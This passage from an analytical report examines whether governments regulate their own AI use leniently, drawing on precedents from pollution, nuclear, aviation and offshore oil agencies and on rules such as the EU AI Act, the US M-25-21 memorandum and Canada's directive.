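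Sharkey also argues that using AI can show officials why a market needs regulation. An agency that cannot get documentation from its vendor, for example, sees firsthand that sellers know much more than buyers. She adds that firms may have more confidence in rules from a government that uses AI. Ball, who is otherwise skeptical of government regulators, agrees that governing AI probably requires using it, just as no one could govern the internet well without going online, but he doubts that agencies will adopt AI quickly enough.

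How much a government learns probably depends on how it uses AI. It learns more by building a model than by subscribing to one, and where contractors do much of the work, much of the experience may stay with them. The lessons also have to reach the people who write the rules. That is easier at CMS, which both uses and regulates AI, than in a government whose benefits office and AI regulator never speak.

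Expertise would help even an agency with distorted incentives, but it would not fix the incentives. Suppose that experience doubles the value of scrutiny in the illustrative example, from 8√s to 16√s, while the agency still gets credit for only a quarter of it. The agency raises its scrutiny from 1 unit to 3.1 because it now gets more credit for each unit. The public gains a lot from the extra skill, but scrutiny remains far below the best amount, which rises from 6.4 units to 8.8.

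Public AI could also give a government a new stake in the market it regulates. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that a public model must be at least competitive with private ones or risk irrelevance. A government whose own model is struggling might hesitate to impose a safety rule that would delay the next version.

### Governments are not one actor

Governments contain many bodies with different interests, but the theories so far treat the user and the regulator as one agency, or as agencies with the same interests. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs many high-impact AI systems, but it does not write the rules for commercial AI. A consumer protection agency that enforces those rules may not care whether the department's software becomes more expensive.

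Agencies can also restrain each other. In *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, J.R. DeShazo and Freeman (2005) modeled how agencies take part in one another's decisions. Biber writes that the lobbying agency's comments have little or no legal force, but they can persuade, attract political attention and press the other agency to measure what it has neglected. For example, wildlife agencies send recommendations to the federal regulator that relicenses hydropower dams. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) examined 933 of these recommendations and found that a new law substantially altered the regulator's decisions.

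This argument is weaker where one office directs the others. OMB both promotes federal AI and sets the safeguards for it, so it holds both roles even if no other agency does. The US president also gained more control over regulators in June 2026, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended what Caputo describes as a ninety-year settlement that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. A president who wants faster adoption now has more power over officials who might object, although the ruling does not show that any president has used that power to speed adoption.

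Elected leaders may also want the imbalance. Biber considered whether the Forest Service had failed Congress or obeyed it, since parts of Congress kept asking for more timber. Similarly, an agency that puts rollout ahead of scrutiny may be following the White House's priorities. A separate AI regulator would then change little, because the leaders who prefer rollout would also decide its budget.

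Governments may regulate their own AI lightly for reasons unrelated to self-interest. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, expects legislatures to avoid strict new laws because AI can both cause and correct error, bias and inequity, so every example of harm has a matching example of success. AI is also hard to define in a statute. A narrow definition misses crude tools that have worried critics for years, and a broad one covers nearly everything a modern government does. Engstrom adds that new procedures could weaken a government that is already too cautious.

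Much of this also applies to businesses, whose AI has mixed effects too and is just as hard to define. It is therefore a better explanation for a general reluctance to regulate than for a law that binds a company but exempts a public agency doing the same thing. Engstrom's concern about overcautious government could justify such an exemption, but legislators who shared that concern would presumably say so.

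### Telling the theories apart

Each theory leads to expectations that researchers could check:

- **The multitask problem:** agencies neglect scrutiny most where harm is hardest to count, even for software that their own staff built. Scrutiny improves when someone starts counting the harm or when leaders stop rewarding adoption.
- **Political instruction:** scrutiny rises and falls with the priorities of elected leaders, in many agencies at about the same time.
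- **Capture through knowledge:** regulators who know less than the industry rely on companies' own tests and are more lenient, even if they use no AI themselves. Hiring specialists makes them stricter.
- **The capability-accountability trap:** the more technical an agency's AI becomes, the more its overseers check paperwork instead of the quality of decisions.
- **Learning by using:** agencies with experience of AI, especially of building it, write more precise rules and find more faults than similar agencies without it.
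- **Divided government:** agencies with a stake of their own are lenient and other agencies are not, and the two kinds disagree on the record.
- **Engstrom's ambiguity:** legislatures are about as reluctant to regulate AI in which the government has no stake.

Comparing agencies that use a lot of AI with agencies that use little would reveal little about whether experience or self-interest affects how they regulate, because the two grow together. The agency that knows the most about a system is often the one that would lose the most if a regulator banned it. A better test would follow one agency when only one of these factors changes, for example after it retires a system but keeps the staff who ran it. If the agency becomes stricter toward other users of similar systems, its stake in the system probably contributed to its earlier leniency.

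Strictness is an imperfect measure. An agency might drop a requirement because it has learned from experience that the requirement does no good, or out of self-interest because the requirement was expensive. The rulebook would look the same either way. Telling the two apart requires data on whether errors increased afterwards, which an agency that neglects scrutiny is unlikely to have collected.

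## What earlier agencies with two roles show

Pollution law allows a better comparison between governments and private companies than AI does so far. In the United States, both own power plants, hospitals and water utilities, and both must obey the same federal pollution laws. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers those laws with the states, records violations and penalties at each facility.

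### Governments as polluters

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, used these records to test whether public owners break the rules more often than private ones, and whether regulators punish them less. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. They also studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

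Public facilities could have more violations for reasons unrelated to public ownership. A public hospital, for example, may serve a poorer county. Konisky and Teodoro therefore adjusted for each county's income, poverty, unemployment and racial makeup, for the state and year, and for the facility's earlier violations. They also adjusted for the facility's size and, for water utilities, its age and water source.

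| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the Clean Air Act in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a "high-priority" violator of that act | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaking health rules for drinking water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Breaking testing and reporting rules for drinking water | 29% more violations | Yes |
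| Receiving any sanction for a Clean Air Act violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Receiving a fine for a Clean Air Act violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Facing formal action for a drinking water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The air pollution gaps are smaller than they sound. In a given year, about 11% of the plants and hospitals were violating the act and about 5% were high-priority violators, so public ownership added roughly one percentage point to each figure. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the sample to all kinds of large polluters, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to the variety of facilities in the larger sample.

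The evidence on penalties is weaker than the evidence on violations, since only one of the three differences is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro treat the drinking water result as support for their argument even though it is not significant, because their data cover nearly every case. But a gap at least that large would occur almost one time in five even if ownership made no difference.

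They explain the pattern by comparing incentives. A company can often pay for cleaner equipment by raising its prices, while the manager of a city utility has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. A company that breaks the law may also lose customers and investors, which a public utility has less reason to fear. Penalties are also harder to use against public bodies. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to serve, and a regulator can't realistically close a city's only water supplier. The EPA, they write, "could hardly threaten to put the U.S. Navy out of business". Regulators may also sympathize with managers who are fellow public servants.

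Public agencies can also turn to political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of administrative and court battles over environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. Congress then exempted the dam.

The study did not measure any of these costs, so other explanations are possible. Public facilities may be short of money or take on work that companies avoid, which county averages would not fully capture. Regulators might then be lenient because the facilities cannot pay, rather than because they are public. Researchers also disagree to some extent about the basic finding. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that public and private water systems comply about equally well. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the 2008 analysis does show several differences between the two, and that it broadly agrees with theirs after accounting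 for differences in method.

Older, cruder figures suggest the same pattern. Davies and Probst reported in *Regulating Government* that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act, and that two thirds of the major facilities in significant noncompliance were public. That share is high partly because governments own most large sewage plants.

In most of these cases, one level of government was regulating facilities owned by another. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities, while federal and state officials did most of the enforcing. The study therefore does not directly test how governments regulate their own facilities, where one might expect more leniency.

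### Regulators with a second job

Carrigan (2012) tested whether regulators perform worse when they also have another major function. The study, a dissertation titled *Structured to Fail?*, became a book of the same title in 2017. He measured performance using the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which OMB used to grade nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. He used only the part of the grade that covered whether programs met their goals. He averaged the scores of 1,062 programs by agency, giving more weight to programs with more money, which produced scores for 144 agencies.

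The 38 agencies that combined regulation with something else scored 47.9 out of 100 on average. The 95 that did no regulating scored 56.2, and the 11 that only regulated scored 63.3. After Carrigan adjusted for funding and political leaning, the agencies with combined roles still scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest, and the gap was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. Closing it would raise the average score of agencies with combined roles by 20%.

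This supports the complaint that double mandates do harm, but not the usual explanation that agencies sacrifice regulation to their other work. If that were so, their regulatory programs should have scored worse than their other programs. The regulatory programs averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2, so the agencies did about equally badly at both jobs.

That result may not be a fair test of the multitask theory, though it seems to count against it. The theory predicts that agencies neglect the work that nobody measures, but OMB graded programs against written goals that someone had tried to measure. An agency that met its target for the number of inspections could score well even if its inspectors were no longer thorough.

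Confusion about goals explains part of the gap in performance. In a federal staff survey, 29% of employees at the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. The gap remained after Carrigan accounted for this confusion.

The scores have other weaknesses. OMB was grading its own administration's programs, and agencies with a conservative reputation did much better under President George W. Bush. A difference in reputation like the one between the Departments of Labor and the Interior was worth about 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was studying, although he adjusted for reputation in some of his models. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a heavy-handed regulator might also score well for working efficiently even if it ruined an industry. Finally, Congress may give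 double mandates to agencies whose work is difficult anyway, in which case separating the jobs would not raise their scores by 20%.

### Nuclear power and aviation

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. Throughout the 1960s and early 1970s, critics alleged that its safety programs were too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the damage from one, though no single accident exposed the conflict between its roles. In 1974, Congress assigned safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate energy research agency.

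The new commission opened in January 1975 and inherited the old one's regulatory staff. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator, even though the law had removed the duty to promote nuclear power.

Japan's safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. In September 2012, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry, replaced the agency.

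Of the four cases, Japan's shows the clearest change in behavior after the roles were separated. The new authority made every reactor meet stricter standards before it could restart, and in 2024 it refused a restart for the first time. The separation was not complete, though, because a 2023 law gave the industry ministry the decision on how long reactors may operate. It is also hard to know how much of the strictness came from the new structure, since almost any Japanese regulator would have faced pressure to be strict after Fukushima.

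The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty both to promote civil aviation and to make it safe. In May 1996, a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Federal investigators blamed the airline, its maintenance contractor and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in October 1996. The House and Senate negotiators wrote that they did not intend the change to alter the agency's organization or functions. They wanted to address a public perception that promoting aviation conflicted with regulating its safety. Deaths on US airlines fell steeply over the following decade, but airlines and manufacturers were also changing their safety practices.

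A regulator that has lost its duty to promote an industry can evidently still fail because it depends on the industry's knowledge. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA, which no longer had a promotional duty, had let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and it did not fully understand the flight control software involved in both crashes.

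### The offshore oil regulator

The Minerals Management Service leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling, and collected the government's share of the proceeds. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's breakup. The revenue office became separate in October 2010, and leasing and safety regulation became the work of two separate bureaus a year later.

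The government had created this double mandate to solve earlier problems. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan traces MMS to complaints that the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, was failing to collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year from oil companies. The Survey also shared responsibility for offshore drilling with another bureau, which a House committee blamed for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Interior Secretary James Watt combined the work in MMS in 1982, with broad support.

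After the spill, critics argued that the agency's structure gave it a reason not to restrict drilling, because it collected revenue that depended on production. They also argued that the leasing staff had a reason to keep oil companies interested in new leases.

Carrigan gives the argument about revenue little weight because the agency already kept the two jobs apart. The revenue staff were mostly accountants and business specialists in Colorado, while the engineers and inspectors worked near the Gulf. The two groups cooperated so poorly that they had trouble sharing data. A 2008 scandal took place on the revenue side, where some MMS employees accepted gifts from oil companies and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

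Carrigan takes the conflict between leasing and safety more seriously, since the same close-knit program handled both. In his dissertation, he accepts that this made it possible for development to override safety, but argues that the pressure to favor development came mainly from politicians and the public. From 1982 to 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. From 1996 to 2009, they testified at only one, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Public opinion moved in the same direction. In 1990, Americans told Gallup by nearly four to one that the environment should take priority over economic growth, but by early 2010 growth was ahead by 15 percentage points.

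Others put more blame on the regulator. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) called the spill "entirely preventable" and argued that regulatory failures had made it possible. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) describes a weak agency that the industry had long exploited. It also quotes the national commission on the spill, which named "failure of industry management" as the root cause. These explanations are compatible, because the companies made the fatal mistakes and a stricter regulator might have caught some of them.

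Carrigan's evidence shows that political pressure mattered, but it does not fully separate that pressure from the government's own stake in drilling revenue. Congress had a financial reason to favor offshore drilling because the proceeds went to the Treasury. According to the Cato Institute review, Congress nearly abolished MMS about a decade after its creation, and bringing in money helped secure the agency's future. The conflict of interest may therefore have existed in Congress as well as in the agency, in which case breaking up the agency would not have removed it.

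### Whether the breakup made drilling safer

Carrigan considers the breakup largely symbolic, citing *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. The new leasing and safety bureaus kept the same computer system and the same New Orleans office, where staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems. To keep information flowing between the bureaus, a task force listed 49 ways in which they depended on each other.

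He sees an advantage in this, because public alarm faded within a year and a symbolic reform left the government free to pursue older plans to improve how it collected oil revenue. In a 2018 interview with Policy Perspectives, he urged policymakers to resist reorganizing agencies after disasters. His argument assumes that the public's calmer views are the better guide. Someone who thinks people usually pay too little attention to rare disasters would instead want the government to act while the alarm lasts and make the reform hard to undo.

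The safety bureau improved slowly. In 2016, GAO found that it had not fully fixed weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement that inquiries had identified after the spill. Some of its investigative procedures dated from before the spill, according to Petroleum News. In February 2017, GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its list of high-risk government programs. GAO later removed it after the bureau worked through more than 180 reform actions, according to the Energy Workforce & Technology Council, an industry body.

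Very large spills are too rare for accident records to settle whether separation worked. MMS had one in its 28 years. If that was the true rate, the old agency would have had about a 58% chance of getting through the next 15 years without another. A clean record under the separate bureaus would therefore be weak evidence. The government also introduced new drilling and workplace safety rules in 2010 and sought more money for oversight, and either could have reduced accidents without any reorganization.

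The separation lasted less than 15 years. In July 2026, the Interior Department finished merging the two bureaus, which Democrats and environmentalists said reversed key reforms made after the spill (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior lawmakers had warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

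Three weeks later, the department proposed looser safety requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic through its Marine Minerals Administration, apparently the merged agency, according to Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*. This was the Trump administration's second attempt, according to Anchondo (2026) in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*. The first came in 2020, when the bureaus were still separate. Although the timing of the second suggests that the merger made leniency easier, the administration wanted looser rules under both structures, which fits Carrigan's view that politics matters more than organizational structure.

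### What carries over to AI

The pollution study is the closest match for AI because it concerns governments that must follow rules in their own operations. The largest gap it found was in the testing and reporting of drinking water. Konisky and Teodoro consider this a better indicator of how owners behave than violations of health rules, which a utility can commit simply because its river is dirty. Many duties in government AI rules are also procedural, such as assessing risks and listing systems in an inventory. If public managers neglect testing and reporting even for drinking water, they may well neglect these duties too.

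Violations of AI rules may also be harder to find. A laboratory can test tap water without the utility's permission, and a power plant is too large to hide. But a person whose claim is refused may not know that software played any part in the decision, and the agency holds most of the records. Outsiders would therefore have trouble telling whether a low count of violations by public agencies reflected good compliance or poor detection.

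The four agency histories match less closely because those agencies promoted an industry or earned money from it, but did not use the technology they regulated, such as reactors or oil rigs, to decide what citizens were owed. A government that uses AI in its decisions has a more direct stake in the technology, which can help or harm safety. A tax office suffers when its software overlooks fraud, so it has a reason to fix that error. Like the companies in the WISeR pilot, it has less reason to fix errors that nobody appeals.

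In one respect, AI should be easier to regulate than a public utility. A city cannot turn off its water while it fixes a violation, but a welfare office can often turn off a new AI system and go back to the old procedure. This makes a regulator's threat to stop the system more believable, at least until the office has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

The regulators in the pollution study were also more independent of the facilities they regulated than AI overseers often are of the AI they oversee. An EPA official who fines a city's power plant works for a different government, while a federal agency decides whether its own software is high-impact. The leniency that Konisky and Teodoro found may therefore understate the leniency in AI oversight, but their evidence on penalties is too mixed to predict by how much.

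A separate AI office would still answer to elected leaders. The offshore bureaus did too, and they stayed separate only as long as those leaders allowed it.

Pressure for reform may also be weaker when government software fails. Deepwater Horizon, Fukushima and the ValuJet crash each led to reform within months or a couple of years, because everyone could see the failure. When software wrongly refuses thousands of claims, each claimant gets a separate letter and may think the mistake happened only to them.

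## The rules governments set for their own AI, and whether they follow them

Public and private power plants in the United States must meet the same pollution limits, so researchers can compare how well each complies. AI rules, by contrast, often treat governments and companies differently. Some favor governments, while others are stricter for governments than for companies.

### Public bodies under the EU AI Act

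The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. Both definitions include public authorities, so by default they have the same duties as companies. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, welfare decisions, policing and border control.

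In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, but it kept nearly all of the special rules for public bodies. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, combines the old and new wording.

Some of those rules are stricter than the rules for companies. Before a public body uses most kinds of high-risk system, it must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights and plan what to do if something goes wrong. Companies have this duty only if they provide public services, score people's credit, or use AI to assess and price life or health insurance. A public body must also register its use in an EU database, and it may not use a system that is not listed there. A private employer that uses such a system to screen job applicants does not have to register its use, although the provider must register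 the system.

Most of the exceptions that favor the state concern security, policing and borders. The broadest exempts AI from the entire Act if it is used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, not the user, so it covers a company working for an intelligence service but not a police force using the same software for ordinary investigations. EU lawmakers had little choice about part of this, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. But governments wrote those treaties, so they are partly responsible for the limit.

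The Act bans police from using live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, except for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life
- to find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country that wants its police to use these exceptions must pass a law allowing this. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

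Other exceptions for police get less attention. The Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, but not in police interviews or border checks. Police need approval within 48 hours when they search recorded footage for a suspect, but not when they first identify a potential suspect from facts linked to the crime. In an emergency, they can start using a high-risk system before it has completed its required checks and request permission while using it or afterward. Providers must normally make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, but this duty doesn't cover AI that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses it to report crimes.

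The 2026 amendments did not change the exceptions for live facial recognition. They added bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse (Council of the European Union, 2026). Both bans apply from December 2, 2026. The ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception for uses that national law permits, such as police investigations. The exception also covers people who test whether a system is safe, so it is not reserved for the state.

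### Registers, deadlines and fines

Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a closed section of the EU database, which only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. They also enter less information than other public bodies. A welfare office must include a summary of its fundamental rights assessment, while a police force need only identify itself and the system. Secrecy does not fully explain the shorter entries, because the public can't see the closed section.

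The public section also became less informative in 2026. A provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it belongs to a high-risk category. The provider must still register the system, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) no longer requires a short summary of its reasons. Regulators can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and citizens can no longer read the summary. The change applies to companies and to public bodies that build their own systems.

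The EU AI Act is stricter about older high-risk systems when they are intended for public authorities. The high-risk duties for areas such as welfare, hiring and policing now begin on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. A company can keep using a system that was on the market before that date without meeting the duties, until the system's design changes significantly. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the 2030 date as covering any type of AI system for public authorities, but the regulation limits it to high-risk ones.

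Lawmakers delayed the starting date but kept the 2030 deadline, which shortened public authorities' grace period from four years to two years and eight months. According to the regulation's preamble, the grace period covers every copy of a model that was lawfully on the market before the starting date. An agency could therefore still buy a copy of such a model in 2029 and use it until August 2030 without meeting the new duties.

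A separate deadline slightly favors the state. AI in the EU's large databases for borders, visas, asylum and criminal records has until the end of 2030 to comply if it was in place before August 2027.

The preamble attributes the general postponement to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act. Governments therefore helped cause the delay, but companies benefit from it at least as much as public bodies do, so the delay is poor evidence that governments were protecting their own systems.

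Governments can treat themselves most leniently on fines. A large company that uses a banned kind of AI faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether, and how much, its own public bodies can be fined. For the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees, the maximum is €1.5 million, and the money goes back into the EU's general budget.

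European data protection law also lets each country decide whether its public authorities can be fined. Germany generally exempts them, while the Dutch data protection authority fined the national tax office €3.7 million in 2022 over an unlawful list of suspected fraudsters. One argument for an exemption is that the public ultimately pays the fine, and a country that rules out fines can still use warnings and other penalties.

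| Matter | Public bodies | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rights assessment before a high-risk use | Usually required | Required only for public services, credit scoring and some insurance |
| Registering the use of a high-risk system | Required, but police and border uses are secret | Not required |
| Older high-risk systems | Must comply by August 2030 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
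| Live facial recognition in public places | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Left to data protection law |
| Largest fine for a banned practice | Each country decides; €1.5 million for EU institutions | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

The history of the police exceptions is some of the better evidence that a government's own stake in a rule can weaken it. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. The Council, which represents national governments that run their own police forces, insisted on exceptions and largely got them. In January 2025, the journalists' group Investigate Europe reported from records of the Council's negotiations that France had led a campaign for broader exemptions for police and security services.

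Those governments may sincerely have believed that facial recognition would save lives, and voters would have blamed them after an attack. These motives would make the exceptions more defensible, but they would still give the governments a stake in using the technology. The same governments accepted extra duties for welfare and tax offices, where AI could save a lot of money. In the EU, governments' desire for cheaper administration seems to have weakened the rules much less than their desire for security did.

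### The American memorandum

In the United States, by contrast, federal agencies have AI-specific duties that federal law does not impose on most businesses, because there is so little federal AI law for companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) found no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August 2026. Federal policy rests largely on presidential orders and agencies' existing powers, and the states supply many of the binding rules.

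The main source of those duties is M-25-21, the memorandum in which OMB told agencies in April 2025 to speed up their use of AI. It directs them to remove barriers to adoption, share code and data, and write AI strategies. For high-impact uses, it also requires them to:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely impact in writing
- monitor its performance and any harm it does
- train the people who operate it
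- keep a human able to intervene
- give people a way to appeal
- consult users and the public

An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver. The agency's own chief AI officer can waive any requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to report waivers to OMB but does not need its permission. The officer can also exempt small, temporary pilots.

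The chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. When OMB issued the memorandum, the White House described these officers as advocates for AI and agents of change. One person therefore has both roles, and the multitask theory suggests that the safeguards will suffer if the officer earns credit mainly for adoption. The arrangement predates the Trump administration, since the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum let the same officers grant waivers on the same two grounds.

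The new memorandum, M-25-21, postponed the safeguards by 16 months. The 2024 version gave agencies until December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, although they could ask for extensions. M-25-21 gave them until April 2026. The EU's delay was also 16 months, but the American one applied only to government systems.

The memorandum is also weaker than a law. A president can replace it without asking Congress, and a person whose claim an agency denies can't sue to enforce the memorandum. An agency that breaks it mainly risks displeasing OMB, which also wants agencies to use more AI. The memorandum also doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

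### Separate rules in Canada and an international treaty

Canada planned to regulate public and private AI separately. Since 2019, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people. Departments must complete a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. Systems at the higher levels require more outside review and a human to make the final decision. Departments must also publish information about these systems, and the federal AI register now provides a broader list.

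Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act for companies in 2022. The bill explicitly excluded federal government institutions, and it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. That left Canada with AI-specific rules for its own departments but no equivalent federal law for business, the reverse of what one would expect from the governance paradox.

Enforcement is less reassuring. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, issues the directive and oversees compliance. Its staff also lead the strategy to get the public service to use AI. A department that ignores the directive answers to colleagues in the same government, whereas the private-sector bill would have allowed large fines.

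The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, also wrote stricter rules for states than for companies. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. A country that joins must apply the treaty to AI used by its public authorities and by companies acting for them. For other companies, the country can apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise after the United States and several other countries reportedly resisted binding rules for business.

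The convention also favors governments on security and enforcement. It does not cover national defense, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Each country must provide independent oversight and report to the other members, but the convention has no court of its own and no fines.

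### Evidence from 135 countries

These examples come from rich democracies with unusually detailed rules. A broader survey, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), suggests that most governments have adopted few rules for their own AI. It covered 135 countries and jurisdictions. Researchers with knowledge of each country answered up to 382 questions using public evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025, and reviewers checked the answers.

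The index gives each country a score out of 100. Government policy counts for 60% of it, wider conditions such as the rule of law for 30%, and the work of civil society for 10%. Countries lose points if there is credible evidence that their governments use AI posing unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance. The average score is about 35. Most of the findings, though, are based on a simpler measure, the share of countries with a "framework" on a topic. A framework can be a binding law or a non-binding strategy.

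| Topic | Countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency of AI in general | 58% |
| Retraining workers | 53% |
| Protecting workers' rights | 29% |
| Environmental effects of AI | 27% |
| Public procurement of AI | 26% |
| Disclosure of government algorithms | 18% |

Coverage averages 42% across all 17 topics. It is lowest for procurement and disclosure, the two topics that most directly restrain a government's own use of AI. Adams and colleagues conclude that governments increasingly treat AI as something to regulate in the market, but not to account for in their own exercise of power.

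The third topic in the index's public-service category is training for government staff. The category's average is 31%, which implies that about half of the countries have a framework on training. So governments are much more likely to plan AI training for officials than to tell the public where they use AI. Training may improve oversight, but a government that mainly wanted to adopt AI would also train its staff.

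The index exaggerates the contrast between government and the market because of how it counts EU law. The researchers gave the 21 EU countries in the sample credit for EU regulations on ten topics, including transparency, but on none of the public-service topics. Yet the AI Act requires public authorities to register their high-risk systems. If all 21 countries gained credit for disclosure, and none of them had it already, the share of countries with credit would rise from 18% to about 33%, still well below the 58% for transparency.

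A general commitment to transparency is also easier to make than a specific duty to disclose. In 60% of the countries with a transparency framework, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had put it into practice. Rules on workers' rights and the environment, which would cost companies the most, are almost as rare as rules on public procurement, so governments may avoid expensive obligations regardless of who bears them. The index therefore supports the claim that governments' rules for themselves are thin, but it is weaker evidence that self-interest is the reason.

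The researchers also found credible evidence of unacceptable-risk AI in 35 countries. More than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The 35 countries include Canada and the Netherlands, which Adams and colleagues praise for disclosing government algorithms. Countries that publish more may look worse because outsiders can find more to criticize, a bias the researchers acknowledge.

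### Whether American agencies comply

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University tested whether US agencies follow the government's rules on AI. They identified 45 legal requirements in two presidential orders from 2019 and 2020 and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They then searched for public evidence that officials had carried out each requirement, and found it for fewer than 40%.

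They also looked at up to 220 individual agencies, depending on the requirement. Nearly half, including some that demonstrably used machine learning, had not published the inventory of AI uses that one of the orders required. Many had also not published plans for how they might regulate AI in their fields.

The second failure involved plans about companies' AI, so agencies were neglecting their duties as regulators as well as users. That looks more like general weakness than an effort to hide their own systems, and Lawrence and colleagues interpreted it as a lack of state capacity. The researchers relied on public information, so some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, but that is a weak defense for an inventory the public is supposed to see.

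Agencies have since complied better with the inventory requirement, but the quality of the information has lagged. In December 2023, GAO reported that 15 of the 20 agency AI inventories it reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate data. In 2024, it found that one of the two cybersecurity uses the Department of Homeland Security had listed was not AI. This error suggests carelessness or confusion rather than concealment, since an agency trying to hide its AI would be unlikely to list a system that wasn't AI.

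In the 2025 inventory, most deployed high-impact uses still lacked some of the required risk information. Agencies failed to report this information, but that does not necessarily mean they broke the rule on safeguards. They compiled the inventory before the April 2026 deadline for those safeguards, and some may still have been finishing their assessments. The next inventory will be a better test, because agencies that leave the same fields blank can no longer say that the safeguards are not yet due.

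Even a complete inventory could give a misleading picture of compliance. If an agency decides that a system is not high-impact, it can skip the safeguards without breaking any rule. Inventories also record whether an agency completed an assessment, but not how good it was. To judge that, an auditor would have to read the assessments and check some of the systems.

### The British register

Britain has no general AI law and relies mostly on existing regulators to oversee companies, but its own departments must follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A department that uses an algorithm to deal directly with the public, or to significantly influence decisions that affect people, has to publish a record explaining what the tool does, why the department uses it and how humans oversee it.

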